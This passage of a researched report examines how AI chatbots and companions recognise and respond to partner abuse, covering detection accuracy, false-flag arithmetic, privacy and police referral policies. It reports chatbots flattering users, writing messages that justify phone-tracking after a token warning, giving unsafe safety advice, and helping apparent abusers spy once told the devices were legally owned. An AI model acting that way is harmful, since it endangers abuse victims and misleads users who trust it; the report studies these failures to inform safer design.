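| Gemini 3 (Google) | 32% | 32% | 36% | 36% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 31% | 31% | 40% | 36% |

The choice of model mattered more than the gender of the people in the stories. When both people were women, Llama found violence in 40% of the stories and GPT in 15%, so the two models must have disagreed on at least a quarter of them. If a company replaced GPT with Llama, its system would start flagging many users whose lives had not changed.

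No experts had judged the posts, so the study measures disagreement between the models and can't show which was right. Llama may have raised many false alarms, GPT may have missed many victims, or both. The researchers also grouped "unclear" answers with "no", so a model that often answered "unclear" would look less sensitive than it was. For Dana, "unclear" might be the best answer, if the system then asked her a question.

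The models disagreed less about the most obvious violence. Each found physical abuse in about 2–6% of the stories, whoever was in them. But Gemini found abuse through technology in 17–19% of the stories, while Grok found it in about 2% or fewer. So all four might well recognise the choking, but whether a system treated the phone checking as abuse could depend on which company built it.

Prama and colleagues emphasise that the models were less likely to report violence when the partner was a woman. Their statistical analysis found this in all four models. The effect was strongest in GPT, where having a female partner roughly halved the odds that the model reported violence against a male victim. An abused man could reasonably object to that. But the reporting rates for the two most common pairings differ less than the paper's conclusion suggests. The rate for men abused by women was lower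 than for women abused by men by about four percentage points for GPT, three for Grok and less than one for Gemini and Llama.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers ran the models at a setting that makes their answers vary somewhat between attempts, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. Gemini's figures for two women and for two men are identical on all ten questions, which looks like a copying error. The paper also gives two names for the OpenAI model. Newer models, or the same ones with different instructions, may give quite different rates. Unless someone compares their answers with careful expert judgments, a company can't know whether a new model is more accurate or just flags more people.

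### One side of the story

Even a model that understood every word perfectly would have only what the user wrote. Suppose a hundred users send an identical message about a violent partner, and thirty of them are in serious danger. Nothing in the text separates the thirty from the others, so however intelligent the model is, its best estimate for each user is a 30% chance of serious danger.

The missing facts may be the most important. Campbell and colleagues compared murdered women with other abused women. Choking raised the odds that a woman was among the murdered about tenfold, a threat to kill fifteenfold, and a threat or assault with a weapon twentyfold. Dana hasn't said whether her partner has threatened her or owns a gun. A missing answer can also be a warning sign. In one of the Manchester models, victims with no recorded answer to the question about choking were more likely to suffer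 later violence, other things being equal, than those who answered either yes or no. The data don't show whether these victims refused to answer or the officer never asked.

Victims also make honest mistakes. In earlier research cited by Grogger and colleagues, about half of the victims who said their abuser had never been in trouble with the police were wrong. This may help explain why police records predicted violence better than victims' answers did. Adding the answers to the records reduced missed cases only from 587 to 561. An AI company has the user's account but not the police records.

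A chatbot has some advantages over an officer with a form. The Manchester victims were answering a stranger in uniform, often soon after an assault, whereas Dana can talk to her companion on a quiet evening and return to the subject next week. For the Danger Assessment, the woman is meant to mark each attack on a calendar, which improves her recall. A companion could easily help with that, but a partner who reads her phone may find the record or influence her answers.

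But an AI system still can't check a user's story with anyone else, or be sure which person is the victim. Prama and colleagues kept only posts that involved exactly two people and made it clear who the victim was. Those cases are easier to judge, and real users will also describe many that involve more people or leave unclear who the victim is.

### Why most flags would be false

A system can be accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a company has a million adult users, 1% of whom are in serious danger from a partner. Its system flags 90% of the users in danger (its sensitivity) and ignores 95% of the others (its specificity). These figures are invented, and the sensitivity and specificity are better than those of any tool in the table of forecasts above.

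| | 1 in 100 in serious danger | 1 in 10,000 in serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| Users in serious danger | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 9,000 | 90 |
| Missed | 1,000 | 10 |
| Wrongly flagged | 49,500 | 49,995 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 0.2% |

The last row is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real. It is so low because people who aren't in danger vastly outnumber those who are, so even a small error rate among them produces a lot of false flags. If *b* is the share of users in danger, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

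positive predictive value = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)).

If 1% of users are in danger, the system would have to leave 99.1% of the other users unflagged for half of its flags to be correct. That figure rises to 99.99% if one in 10,000 users is in danger.

Which column is more realistic depends on what counts as serious danger. If it means any physical or sexual violence in the coming year, the share is well above 1%, since WHO estimates that 11% of women experience this from a partner each year. If it means that the partner will try to kill the user, the share is far lower. So if a company reserves alerts for the very worst cases, most of its flags will be false.

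The system could reduce the share of its flags that are wrong by looking only at users who have already described violence. Suppose 10,000 out of 100,000 such users are in serious danger. With the same error rates, the system would flag 9,000 users correctly and 4,500 wrongly, so two thirds of its flags would be right.

But the error rates wouldn't stay the same. The Danger Assessment has to distinguish which of two women who have been choked by their partners will be choked again, which is much harder than recognizing that someone asking for a lasagne recipe isn't in danger. In the later test that Garcia-Vergara and colleagues report, the assessment identified 69% of the women whose partners tried to kill them and correctly cleared only 56% of the rest. At that accuracy, the system would flag 6,900 of the 100,000 users correctly and 39,600 wrongly, which brings the share of correct flags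 back down to 15%.

Checking users repeatedly increases the number who are wrongly flagged. A clinic may screen a patient once a year, but a chatbot can assess every conversation. If each check had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe user, monthly checks would flag 46% of safe users within a year. The same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, so the total would be lower. Even so, a company that reports an error rate per conversation may be hiding a much higher rate per person.

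Human reviewers could remove some of the false flags before the company shared anything, though they would have the same one-sided account as the AI system. In the first example, they would have to read the private conversations of 58,500 people to find 9,000 who were in danger. Strangers would read about the marriages of the other 49,500 without helping them.

### How sure is sure enough?

A 15% chance of serious danger might still justify an alert. People evacuate when a fire alarm goes off, even if most alarms are false. Whether this reasoning applies to Dana depends on how much an alert helps when the danger is real and how much harm it does when it isn't.

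Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user really is in serious danger. If she is, an alert does her a net benefit of *N*. If she isn't, it does her harm of *F*. On average, then, an alert is worth

*pN* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

The company should send it only if this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives *p*(*N* + *F*) > *F*, so, as long as *N* is positive, *p* must be above a threshold

*p*\* = *F* / (*F* + *N*).

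With *F* set at 1, an *N* of 4 means that an alert in a real case does four times as much good as a false alarm does harm. The threshold is then 0.2, which the system in the first example doesn't meet because only 15% of its flags are correct. If *N* is 0.5, the company would have to be at least 67% sure. If *N* is zero or negative, no degree of accuracy would justify an alert, because it wouldn't help even a user who was certainly in danger.

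People often argue that we should err on the side of acting because missing a victim is much worse than a false alarm, but this assumes that the protection works. Grogger and colleagues reason this way when they illustrate a ratio of ten to one, which corresponds to a threshold of about 9%. Their reasoning makes sense for the police, whose false alarms may mean only that someone received protection she didn't need. However terrible the harm Dana might suffer, *N* is large only if an alert would prevent it. *N* also has to be measured against the help she would otherwise have had, including further conversations with a companion she trusts.

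Nobody has measured *N* for an alert from an AI company. Research on arrest provides a rough guide, but its results range from no average effect in the American trials to a halving of repeat calls in a small group of English cases studied by Amaral and colleagues. An alert also doesn't guarantee an arrest. In the American follow-up by Roehl and colleagues, police arrested only 6% of the men for a domestic violence offence, although a third of the women interviewed again had suffered a new assault.

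Suppose an arrest in a real case does as much good as 20 false alarms do harm, but police arrest the partner after only 3% of alerts, about the rate for emergency calls in the English study. Suppose also that one partner in ten finds out about the alert and retaliates, doing as much harm as 5 false alarms. Arrests then add 0.6 to *N* and retaliation subtracts 0.5, which leaves *N* at 0.1, so the company would need to be 91% sure. If police made an arrest after 30% of alerts, *N* would be 5.5 and the threshold would fall to 15%. The system in the first example would then do about as much good as harm. All these assumptions are guesses, apart from the 3%. But the example shows that the decision can depend more on what the local police do than on how good the model is, and an AI company may know very little about the police in Dana's town.

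Dana's refusal should count in this calculation too. It may be weak evidence about *p*, because she could refuse whether or not she was in danger. But it is evidence about *N*, since she may know that her partner would guess who had talked, or that the last officer who came was his friend. The studies of victims' forecasts don't show how much weight to give this evidence, because they tested whether women could predict violence, not whether they could predict the effects of calling the police.

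The formula treats each user separately, so it leaves out the people who would stop confiding once they heard about the alerts. It also gives very different results for different rungs of the ladder. If the companion asks Dana whether she feels safe tonight when she does, she may be mildly annoyed. With *F* at 0.01 and *N* at 0.2, a 5% chance of danger is enough to justify the question, so a system that is far too inaccurate to call the police may still be accurate enough to ask it.

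### What each kind of error does to people

If the companion treats the choking as an ordinary quarrel and Dana's partner later kills her, the company will have missed a warning that perhaps nobody else received. The figures from New York and Los Angeles show that such a death is a plausible fear for women who have already sought help. But an alert wouldn't prevent every such death. The woman who turned down the police programme died even though officials knew about her.

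An alert can also create danger, especially if it leads to a sudden separation. *Risk Factors for Femicide in Abusive Relationships* (Campbell, Webster and colleagues, 2003) compared 220 women killed by their partners with 343 other abused women in eleven American cities. After the researchers adjusted for several other risks, women who had separated from an abuser after living with him had 3.6 times the odds of being killed. The odds were higher still if the abuser was also highly controlling.

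| Partner highly controlling? | Separated after living together? | Odds of being killed, relative to neither |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.0 |
| Yes | No | 2.9 |
| No | Yes | 3.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 9.0 |

Dana's partner checks her phone, and she says she is staying. If he is highly controlling, an unplanned separation might move her from the second row to the last, where the odds are about three times higher. This supports her caution, but it doesn't prove that separation causes all of the difference. Women may leave because the violence is already getting worse, and when the researchers also accounted for threats and stalking, the figure fell from 9.0 to 4.1. The study also relied on friends and relatives for what had happened to the women who were killed. Relative odds don't show how many women are killed after leaving, and most survive. It is still sensible to let a woman choose when and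 how she leaves, with protection ready, and an alert she doesn't know about takes that choice away.

One finding in the same study favours police involvement. The odds of a killing were about a third as high when the abuser had previously been arrested for domestic violence. Campbell and colleagues note that most of the cities had a coordinated response, which at its best included court reviews, supervision of the men and continuing safety planning with the women. An arrest followed by all of that could well save lives, but it is a different intervention from an alert that brings two officers to the door for ten minutes. The researchers also didn't assign the arrests at random, so the women whose partners had been arrested may have differed in other ways, for instance by being readier to call for help.

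An abusive partner may retaliate even if the couple hasn't separated, as some of the hotline users found after the police came. The reassuring English results concern police visits that ended in an arrest, and a visit that ends without one leaves the couple together. A false alarm can cause harm in the same way, because a jealous partner who has never hit anyone may still want to know what she has been telling the AI system.

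Police contact can also bring other harms to victims and to people the system has wrongly flagged, such as a mistaken arrest like Nora Harding's, the loss of children or, for noncitizens, deportation. The risk of losing children is hard to weigh, because a child in a violent home may need protection, and even specialists find it difficult to judge how much. According to *Safeguarding Children Subjected to Violence in the Family*, tools for assessing dangerous partners improve accuracy only marginally, and fewer studies have examined how dangerous an adult is to a child. The evidence doesn't show how often any of these harms follows a report, so a company can't put reliable numbers on them. They still belong in *F* and *N*, because leaving them out would amount to assuming that they never occur.

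Losing users' trust is itself a harm. Roehl and colleagues warn that an "overzealous response" can discourage victims from using services and the criminal justice system. A user whose AI companion reports her for a joke about her husband may laugh it off, or she may stop confiding in AI systems and even doctors. If she does stop, and her husband becomes violent two years later, the false alarm will have contributed to a missed case.

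The company is more likely to learn of harm when it stays silent than when it sends an alert. If it stays silent and a user dies, her family may find the conversation and take legal action. If it sends an alert and her partner beats her for it, she may just delete the app. Grogger and colleagues suspect that police officers stay bad at assessing risk partly because nobody regularly tells them how their earlier cases turned out. An AI company would have the same problem unless it found a safe way to ask users what happened after it sent alerts about them. Even then, the users who had been harmed most would be the least likely to answer.

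## How do AI assistants and companions respond to abuse now?

A system that recognises abuse can still give advice that gets someone hurt. The most detailed evidence is about technology-facilitated abuse, in which a partner uses phones, trackers, cameras or shared accounts to watch, harass or control someone. Dana's partner checks her phone, which is a simple form of this abuse.

### Expert ratings of four chatbots

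*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots on 193 questions about such abuse. The questions came from Reddit, Quora and earlier research, and were chosen to cover 17 types of abuse and 28 means of committing it. Two of the chatbots were general models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other two, Ruth (built on Claude) and Aimee (built on GPT), are for victims. Fifty-four of the questions seemed to come from people who wanted to spy on a partner, so the main results concern the other 139.

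Two researchers compared the answers with guidance from organisations that help victims and rated them for accuracy, completeness and safety. They rated GPT's answers to all 139 questions but only 43 answers from each of the others, for a total of 268. According to the paper's introduction, 81% of answers were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% left out critical safety warnings. The results section puts imperfect answers at 86%, probably because it also counts answers that failed only on safety.

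The standard was high. An answer could lose marks for not mentioning that spyware can survive a factory reset on a phone whose built-in protections someone has removed, which few friends or police officers would know. But many of the missing warnings were basic. The researchers noted 88 cases in which a chatbot should have warned the user not to alert the abuser before collecting evidence, and 80 in which it should have warned that changing a device or account might make the abuser more dangerous. If Dana asked how to stop her partner reading her messages, changing her passcode would help secure her phone but might put her at greater risk from him.

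Some of the advice didn't work. In 21 cases a chatbot recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, against spyware, hijacked accounts or online harassment, but a VPN stops none of these. In 19 cases a chatbot advised securing the home wifi even though the abuser lived there or had already installed spyware. Three of the four chatbots suggested jamming GPS signals, which is illegal in the United States, or faking them.

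Ordinary users may get worse answers than these, because the researchers told the two general models that the user was a victim and that her safety came first. Simpler prompts had often produced answers that neglected safety. The ratings may also be less reliable than they seem. To check that they agreed, both researchers rated the same 30 answers, and judged them all completely accurate. They later found inaccuracies in 44% of GPT's answers and 62% of Ruth's, so the check doesn't show whether they would have agreed about those.

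Ruth and Aimee did no better overall than the general models. The researchers rated 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, compared with 54% of GPT's, the lowest share. But the comparison is unfair to the specialist chatbots because, to skip the questions both normally ask first, the researchers told them that the user was currently safe and that answering wouldn't put her at risk. They also told Ruth that nobody could monitor the user's device. These assurances gave the chatbots less reason to warn her about her partner. The test is therefore informative about technical advice but provides little evidence of what Ruth or Aimee would do if Dana described the choking.

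### What survivors made of the answers

The same team asked 114 people who had experienced technology-facilitated abuse to rate five answers each. Most felt at least somewhat confident that they could follow the advice. On average, participants were most confident about Aimee's answers, which the researchers had rated the least safe. They were no more confident about the 22 answers that the researchers considered perfect, though 22 is too few to rule out a difference. A company shouldn't assume that users will notice when its advice is dangerous.

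Survivors did notice some dangers, however. Fear of making the abuser worse came up 72 times in their comments. In response to advice to get a separate phone plan, one participant pointed out that her spouse paid the bills and would want to know why she needed it. A chatbot could learn facts like this by asking one question, but the study tested only single answers, with no follow-up.

Complaints that an answer was overwhelming came up 71 times, 41 of them about Ruth. One of Ruth's replies was 692 words long, including a standard introduction about privacy and a request to consider donating. Like the Canadian trial of online safety planning, these complaints hint that a frightened person can use only a limited amount of advice at once.

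### Newer models

AI companies have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 with much more capable models. Prakash and colleagues also did not test the reasoning models of the time, which work through a problem before answering. Newer systems may well give fuller information about spyware and better warnings, but nobody appears to have repeated the full expert test on them.

A narrower test from August 2026 gives some grounds for optimism. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) put one case of coercive control to seven widely used systems in nine languages. The languages differed in how much training text exists and in how far the surrounding culture recognises violence against women. Two systems met the strictest standard in all nine languages, and the paper attributes the uneven results elsewhere to design choices. That is a fair inference, because the two systems' success shows that good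 answers in all nine languages are technically possible. But one case can't show how those two systems would handle others, and real users describe their partners in much less orderly ways. The models differed widely in how often they recognised abuse in the same Reddit posts, which is a reason to expect uneven results with real users' accounts too.

### Chatbots built for victims

Ruth is a chatbot from the Parasol Cooperative, a nonprofit of survivors, advocates and technologists. The National Domestic Violence Hotline offers it on its website in more than 80 languages, for people who can't safely speak to an advocate or aren't ready to. In a five-week pilot, users started nearly 8,000 chats, over nine times as many as the Hotline had expected, and 78% of users said the responses were helpful. One wrote that she had been too afraid to talk to a person. The results show that many people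 want such a service, but not what happened to the users afterwards.

Aimee is the main feature of the website Aimee Says. Its co-founder Anne Wintemute told Nonprofit Quarterly that people can say anything to an AI system because it will never reply, "I'll call your mom." AinoAid, the third of these chatbots, came out of a European Union project and operates in Austria, Finland, Germany, Spain and the French island of La Réunion. It draws its answers from material written by domestic violence experts, which lowers the risk that it will invent a law or phone number.

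| Chatbot | When a user describes danger | What it promises about privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Encourages her to contact a live advocate if she can do so safely | A notice says that the chat is not stored and disappears when she closes or resets it |
| Aimee | Helps her find an emergency service she can use; if she can't call 911, asks whether she could call someone else | Staff can't read her chats unless she gives them access |
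| AinoAid | Adds a card with helplines and local services when its software detects risk | She needs no account; software removes names and addresses from the chat, and the rest stays on servers in the EU |

None of these responses involves telling anyone else without the user's agreement, and all of them belong on the lower rungs of the ladder. But a chatbot can still pressure the user. Wintemute says that Aimee tries to help users overcome emotional barriers to seeking emergency help. That could be what a woman needs if she is ashamed to call, but unwelcome if she has good reason to think the police would make things worse.

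Survivors have asked for more than a list of phone numbers; they want a quick way to reach someone, and they want to decide when to use it. Vogt, Giljohann and colleagues (2025), in *From needs assessment to usability testing*, interviewed 80 women in five countries while developing the chatbot AinoAid. Several wanted an emergency button that would connect them to the police, a hospital or a shelter. One said of the chatbot's tone, "Point out, but don't push!" Another suggested that it could forward the conversation to a professional, with the victim's consent, so that she wouldn't have to explain everything again.

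Vogt and colleagues object that contacting services through the chatbot would undermine users' anonymity, and an ambulance does need an address. An optional button could resolve most of this conflict, because only users who pressed it would have to identify themselves. It is harder to decide what the chatbot should do when a user is in danger and doesn't press the button.

The team also surveyed 669 people in Germany who had tried AinoAid. About 93% said it felt safe to use, but only 17% had personally experienced domestic violence, and few of the rest had to worry about a partner finding the chat. Vogt and colleagues say they deliberately left out most survivors to spare them an unfinished product. As a result, the survey can't support the paper's conclusion that AinoAid is a "safe, accessible, and effective gateway" for survivors. One author works for the company that developed AinoAid.

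### How private is private?

Ruth's promise would suit Dana best of the three, because a chat that no longer exists can't turn up on her phone or in a lawsuit. In a comment on a Center for Humane Technology newsletter, someone writing for Parasol adds that Parasol doesn't sell user data or use it to train its model. But the Hotline reported that users had sent more than 80,000 messages in the pilot, and that Ruth had encouraged many of them to contact an advocate. So someone must have kept some record of the chats, even if it contained none of the users' words.

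Aimee's promise depends on who controls access, because a user who can give staff access to her account could also be forced to give it to her partner.

AinoAid's privacy claims are overstated. Vogt and colleagues say that the service neither stores nor processes personal data, that Europe's data protection law therefore doesn't apply, and that they chose not to do a formal risk assessment. Yet software has to process a name to remove it, and deleting names doesn't always make a story anonymous. If a woman in a small Finnish town describes her husband's job, their three children and the night he broke her wrist, her neighbours could easily recognise her.

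The problem is worse with general assistants, because their makers keep conversations for other purposes and courts can order them to keep more. In June 2025 the National Network to End Domestic Violence warned survivors about one such order, which required OpenAI to keep deleted chats because of a lawsuit by the *New York Times*. The order covered even "Temporary Chat" conversations, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that autumn.

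None of these promises protects a user whose partner is reading over her shoulder. Ruth, Aimee and AinoAid all have a quick exit button. Ruth and AinoAid also recommend private browsing, which leaves no history on the device but does nothing against spyware. In the most candid warning, Victim Support Finland tells people not to use its chatbot, RIKUbot, on a device that someone may be monitoring, and suggests a friend's phone or a library computer. It also admits that RIKUbot may fail to recognise an emergency, can't assess risk as reliably as a specialist, and can't connect the user to a person.

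That admission matters because no one has shown that any of these chatbots handles emergencies well. In *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*, Bailo, Carsana and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 sources on AI tools for victims and the services that help them. Sixteen described designs or technical tests, and eleven asked people what they thought of a tool or audited how it worked. None tested the whole path from a disclosure to a human helper in a working service, or tracked whether users reached help or came to harm. Bailo and colleagues also warn that too many false alarms could overwhelm responders and leave the users in most danger waiting longer.

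### What developers tell general models to do

Many victims will never find a specialist chatbot. Our Wave, which supports survivors of sexual harm, describes a survey of 645 people, including 259 survivors of sexual assault, in which at least one in four used AI chatbots to help process their experiences. The responses victims get from general chatbots depend partly on the instructions developers give the models.

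OpenAI said in August 2025 that if a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also tells them to avoid flattery. The September 2025 edition says they should not take it upon themselves to enforce laws or morality, so a model shouldn't decide on its own to report Dana's partner.

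In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term wellbeing. When a legal choice endangers only the person making it, Claude should generally lean towards respecting it. But if someone's life is at risk, Claude should always refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the business using the model has told it. A company could therefore tell a companion built on Claude to stay in character, but could not make it withhold an emergency number from a user who is being strangled.

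These rules fit Dana's case quite well if a model treats leaving as her decision and the danger of choking as a fact. The risk is that a model will apply OpenAI's advice about break-ups to the danger as well as the decision, and list the pros and cons of a man who strangles her as if strangling were a minor fault. The published safety material for Apertus, an open Swiss model, treats staying neutral about threats as a risk.

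The rules are less clear about what counts as an emergency. Dana mentions one choking but doesn't say when it happened. A cautious model would treat this as a risk to life and give her a number to call. Another might treat it as no immediate danger and continue with the birthday message. The rules also only describe what developers want, and the evidence on how models behave is less reassuring.

### Agreeing with the user, and deciding for her

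Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. The team also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that relies on user ratings may make the problem worse.

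Most of these conflicts did not involve abuse, and being less willing to repair a relationship may be good if the partner is violent. But sycophancy could also hurt Dana by reinforcing self-blame, which is common among victims. If she writes that her partner only choked her because she provoked him, an agreeable model may accept that it was her fault. Her partner could describe her as hysterical to the same app and get just as much sympathy. The app could also convince another user that an inconsiderate but harmless boyfriend is an abuser.

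Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the AI might weaken people's own judgment. In the worst cases, Claude made confident moral judgments about people based only on the user's account, or wrote complete personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common when people talked about relationships. Users tended to rate such conversations more highly than others.

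The researchers measured the potential for harm, since they couldn't see what happened in users' lives. Some of those confident judgments may have been correct. If a woman describes years of threats and beatings, a model doesn't help her by refusing to call it abuse because it has heard only one side. It is better for the model to judge the act than the man. It can say that choking someone is dangerous and is abuse, which is true whatever the partner might say in his defence. But if it says "He is a narcissist and you must leave him", it relies on a diagnosis it can't make and makes a decision that isn't its to make.

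Messages that an assistant writes for victims to send are a particular risk. A model may write Dana a calm, firm text telling her partner that she won't accept his behaviour any more. A therapist might admire the text, but her partner could read it as a threat to leave. Before writing anything an abuser will read, an assistant should ask how he is likely to react.

### When the abuser is typing

*Invisible No More*, a piece of research for Refuge, is one of several warnings that chatbots can also help abusers. In the study by Prakash and colleagues, all four chatbots gave some help with questions that seemed to come from people who wanted to spy on a partner. Ruth and Aimee answered two thirds of these questions. In their standard introduction, the researchers told Ruth that every question concerned devices the user legally owned. This would have made a request to install spyware look more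 innocent, but an abuser could make the same claim.

Claude, one of the stricter systems in the audit by Lyu and colleagues, failed to refuse 54 requests for messages justifying digital abuse. Of these requests, 37 involved tracking or monitoring. In 43 of the 54 cases, Claude gave a warning and then complied. Typically, the reply acknowledged that the behaviour was wrong, recast it as care or openness between partners, and ended with a message for the abuser to send. A man who wanted to justify checking Dana's phone could delete the warning and use the rest.

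Telling a system that its reply was harmful had little effect beyond that chat. The system always agreed, but when the researchers sent the same requests in new chats a week later, Claude produced harmful text for all 54 again, and ChatGPT did so for 140 of its 142. A correction in one chat doesn't change the model for the next, so only the company can fix the problem. Adding a warning about abuse at the start of the prompt had already shown that this was possible. It is hard to do this without turning away victims, who may ask how trackers work because they suspect there is one in their car.

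### Companion apps

There is very little evidence about companions. The studies by Prakash and Lyu tested general assistants and chatbots meant for victims, and no one seems to have published a comparable test of how Replika, Character.AI or a similar app responds when a user says that her partner choked her. Results for general assistants may not apply to companions. A company can give a companion a personality and tell it to stay in character, and an app playing a jealous boyfriend might treat phone checking as a sign of love.

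Research on the companies' terms is easier to find. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) examined the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic AI platforms from Western countries and China. It found that the platforms often treat intimate disclosures as reusable data and give themselves broad permission to store them, analyse them and train models on them. Under terms like these, a company could use Dana's account of the choking to improve its next product even though she wanted nobody to know, whereas Ruth's maker promises to keep nothing.

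But Ruth's privacy has a drawback. RIKUbot and Ruth can't return to an old conversation, so if Dana mentions one choking in March and another in June, they can't connect the two. A companion that remembers past conversations could, and it could also bring back the plan they made in March, but her partner might read those saved conversations too. No published study has measured whether the benefit of memory outweighs that risk.

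## When do AI companies tell someone outside the conversation?

An AI company can pass what Dana types to the police without waiting for a request. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) calls this proactive referral. The paper examined six large American companies and found that only OpenAI had published both the steps that lead to a referral and the kind of risk that justifies one.

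### OpenAI's route to the police

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software scans conversations for signs of violence or rule-breaking. When it flags messages, a trained reviewer reads them and the surrounding conversation, and looks at how the user has behaved over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against "structured criteria" that OpenAI hasn't published. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI doesn't mention any appeal against a referral to the police.

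The software might well flag Dana's message, since it describes violence. A reviewer would then read about the choking, which Dana wanted nobody to know about. But the reviewer's job is to decide whether the user has broken the rules or may attack someone, and neither applies to Dana. If staff follow the published steps, they will probably dismiss the flag, leaving her no safer.

If Dana's partner were the user instead and typed that he was going to kill her tonight, she would be one of the "others" the rule protects. Officers might then come to her door even though she hadn't told anyone anything.

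### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account whose owner had described scenarios involving gun violence. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* says about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police, because it had found no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

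OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister later that month. She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so it can refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred this account. The killer had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

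O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, which suggests it began before the shooting. But the account was already closed by then, and she doesn't mention anyone reviewing old cases. A looser rule could have helped only if someone had applied it to the people OpenAI had already banned, and the police would still have had to act on the report.

Under the looser rule, OpenAI will also report people who were never going to hurt anyone, and it hasn't published how many. Cheon and colleagues worry that the rule could lead the company to report users for what they might do rather than for plans they have revealed. But companies are under pressure to report more. O'Leary promised Canada's ministers further changes to the criteria and a direct line to Canadian police. By September, a lawsuit in California alleged that OpenAI should have alerted the police to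 warning signs in a user's conversations, according to NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026). After Tracey Thurman won her case, American police departments came under similar pressure to make arrests.

### An arrest in Florida

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages and its human reviewers reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a felony charge under a Florida law on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. According to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a "diary". This was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August, according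 to a Tom's Hardware headline linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

A rule aimed at dangerous users can also catch victims, though it is hard to blame a company for reporting someone who threatens to shoot police officers and says she has just got a gun. Suppose Dana writes one night that she will kill her partner if he touches her again, and the next day that she has bought a gun. Her messages would look much like the ones in Florida. She may only be venting or want the gun for protection, but she may also mean it, since some abused women do kill their partners. A reviewer who saw only those two messages could report Dana as the danger, much as officers arrested Nora Harding after seeing the scratches on her boyfriend. The reviewer would need to read back far enough to find the choking.

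### Trusted Contact

OpenAI also has a way of telling someone other than the police. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults, which works as follows:

1. The user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role, and has a week to accept it.
3. If software later detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns her that it may notify her contact. It also encourages her to get in touch with the contact herself and suggests ways to start the conversation.
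4. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
5. If they are seriously concerned, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, by text or in the app. It explains that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in and links to expert guidance. It includes nothing the user wrote.
6. The user can change or remove her contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

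This is much gentler than a referral to the police. The user chooses who would get the message, learns that one may be coming and has a chance to talk to that person first. But the feature covers only self-harm. If Dana had named her sister in January and mentioned the choking in June, her sister would get no message. Dana wants that in June, but it may not be what she expected when she named her sister.

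To extend the feature to partner abuse, OpenAI would have to add a trigger, write different guidance for the person contacted, and get the user's agreement to a different message. If Dana's sister learns that Dana has talked about harming herself, she will probably phone Dana, and the call will probably do some good. If she learns that Dana was choked by her partner, she may phone him, or drive over and confront him.

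### When the trusted contact is the abuser

Dana's partner checks her phone, so he could name himself as her contact in the settings and accept the invitation. Or Dana may have chosen him herself before he first hurt her, because people often name their partners as emergency contacts.

Now suppose she writes that she can't go on, and the reviewers decide to notify him. The message wouldn't mention the choking, but it would reveal that she had been confiding in ChatGPT, and he might demand to see what she wrote. He could also use the message against her. One Australian survivor's partner warned her that she would end up in a psychiatric institution, and a man who makes that threat could cite a technology company's message to support it.

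The warning in the third step gives Dana some protection, since she could remove him before the message goes out. But she might have less than an hour to do it, while she is thinking about suicide. OpenAI doesn't explain whether removing a contact stops a review that has already begun, or whether the contact finds out. It also doesn't describe any check that the user chose the contact freely, or any rule that reviewers should withhold the message if the user has described the contact as violent.

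OpenAI could reduce the risk by asking the user whether her contact has ever hurt or frightened her. Her partner could answer for her when he sets up the feature, so asking again just before sending the message would be more useful. If she said yes, ChatGPT could withhold the message and still give her a crisis line. Withholding it is risky if she is suicidal, but alerting a partner who is part of the reason she is suicidal could be worse.

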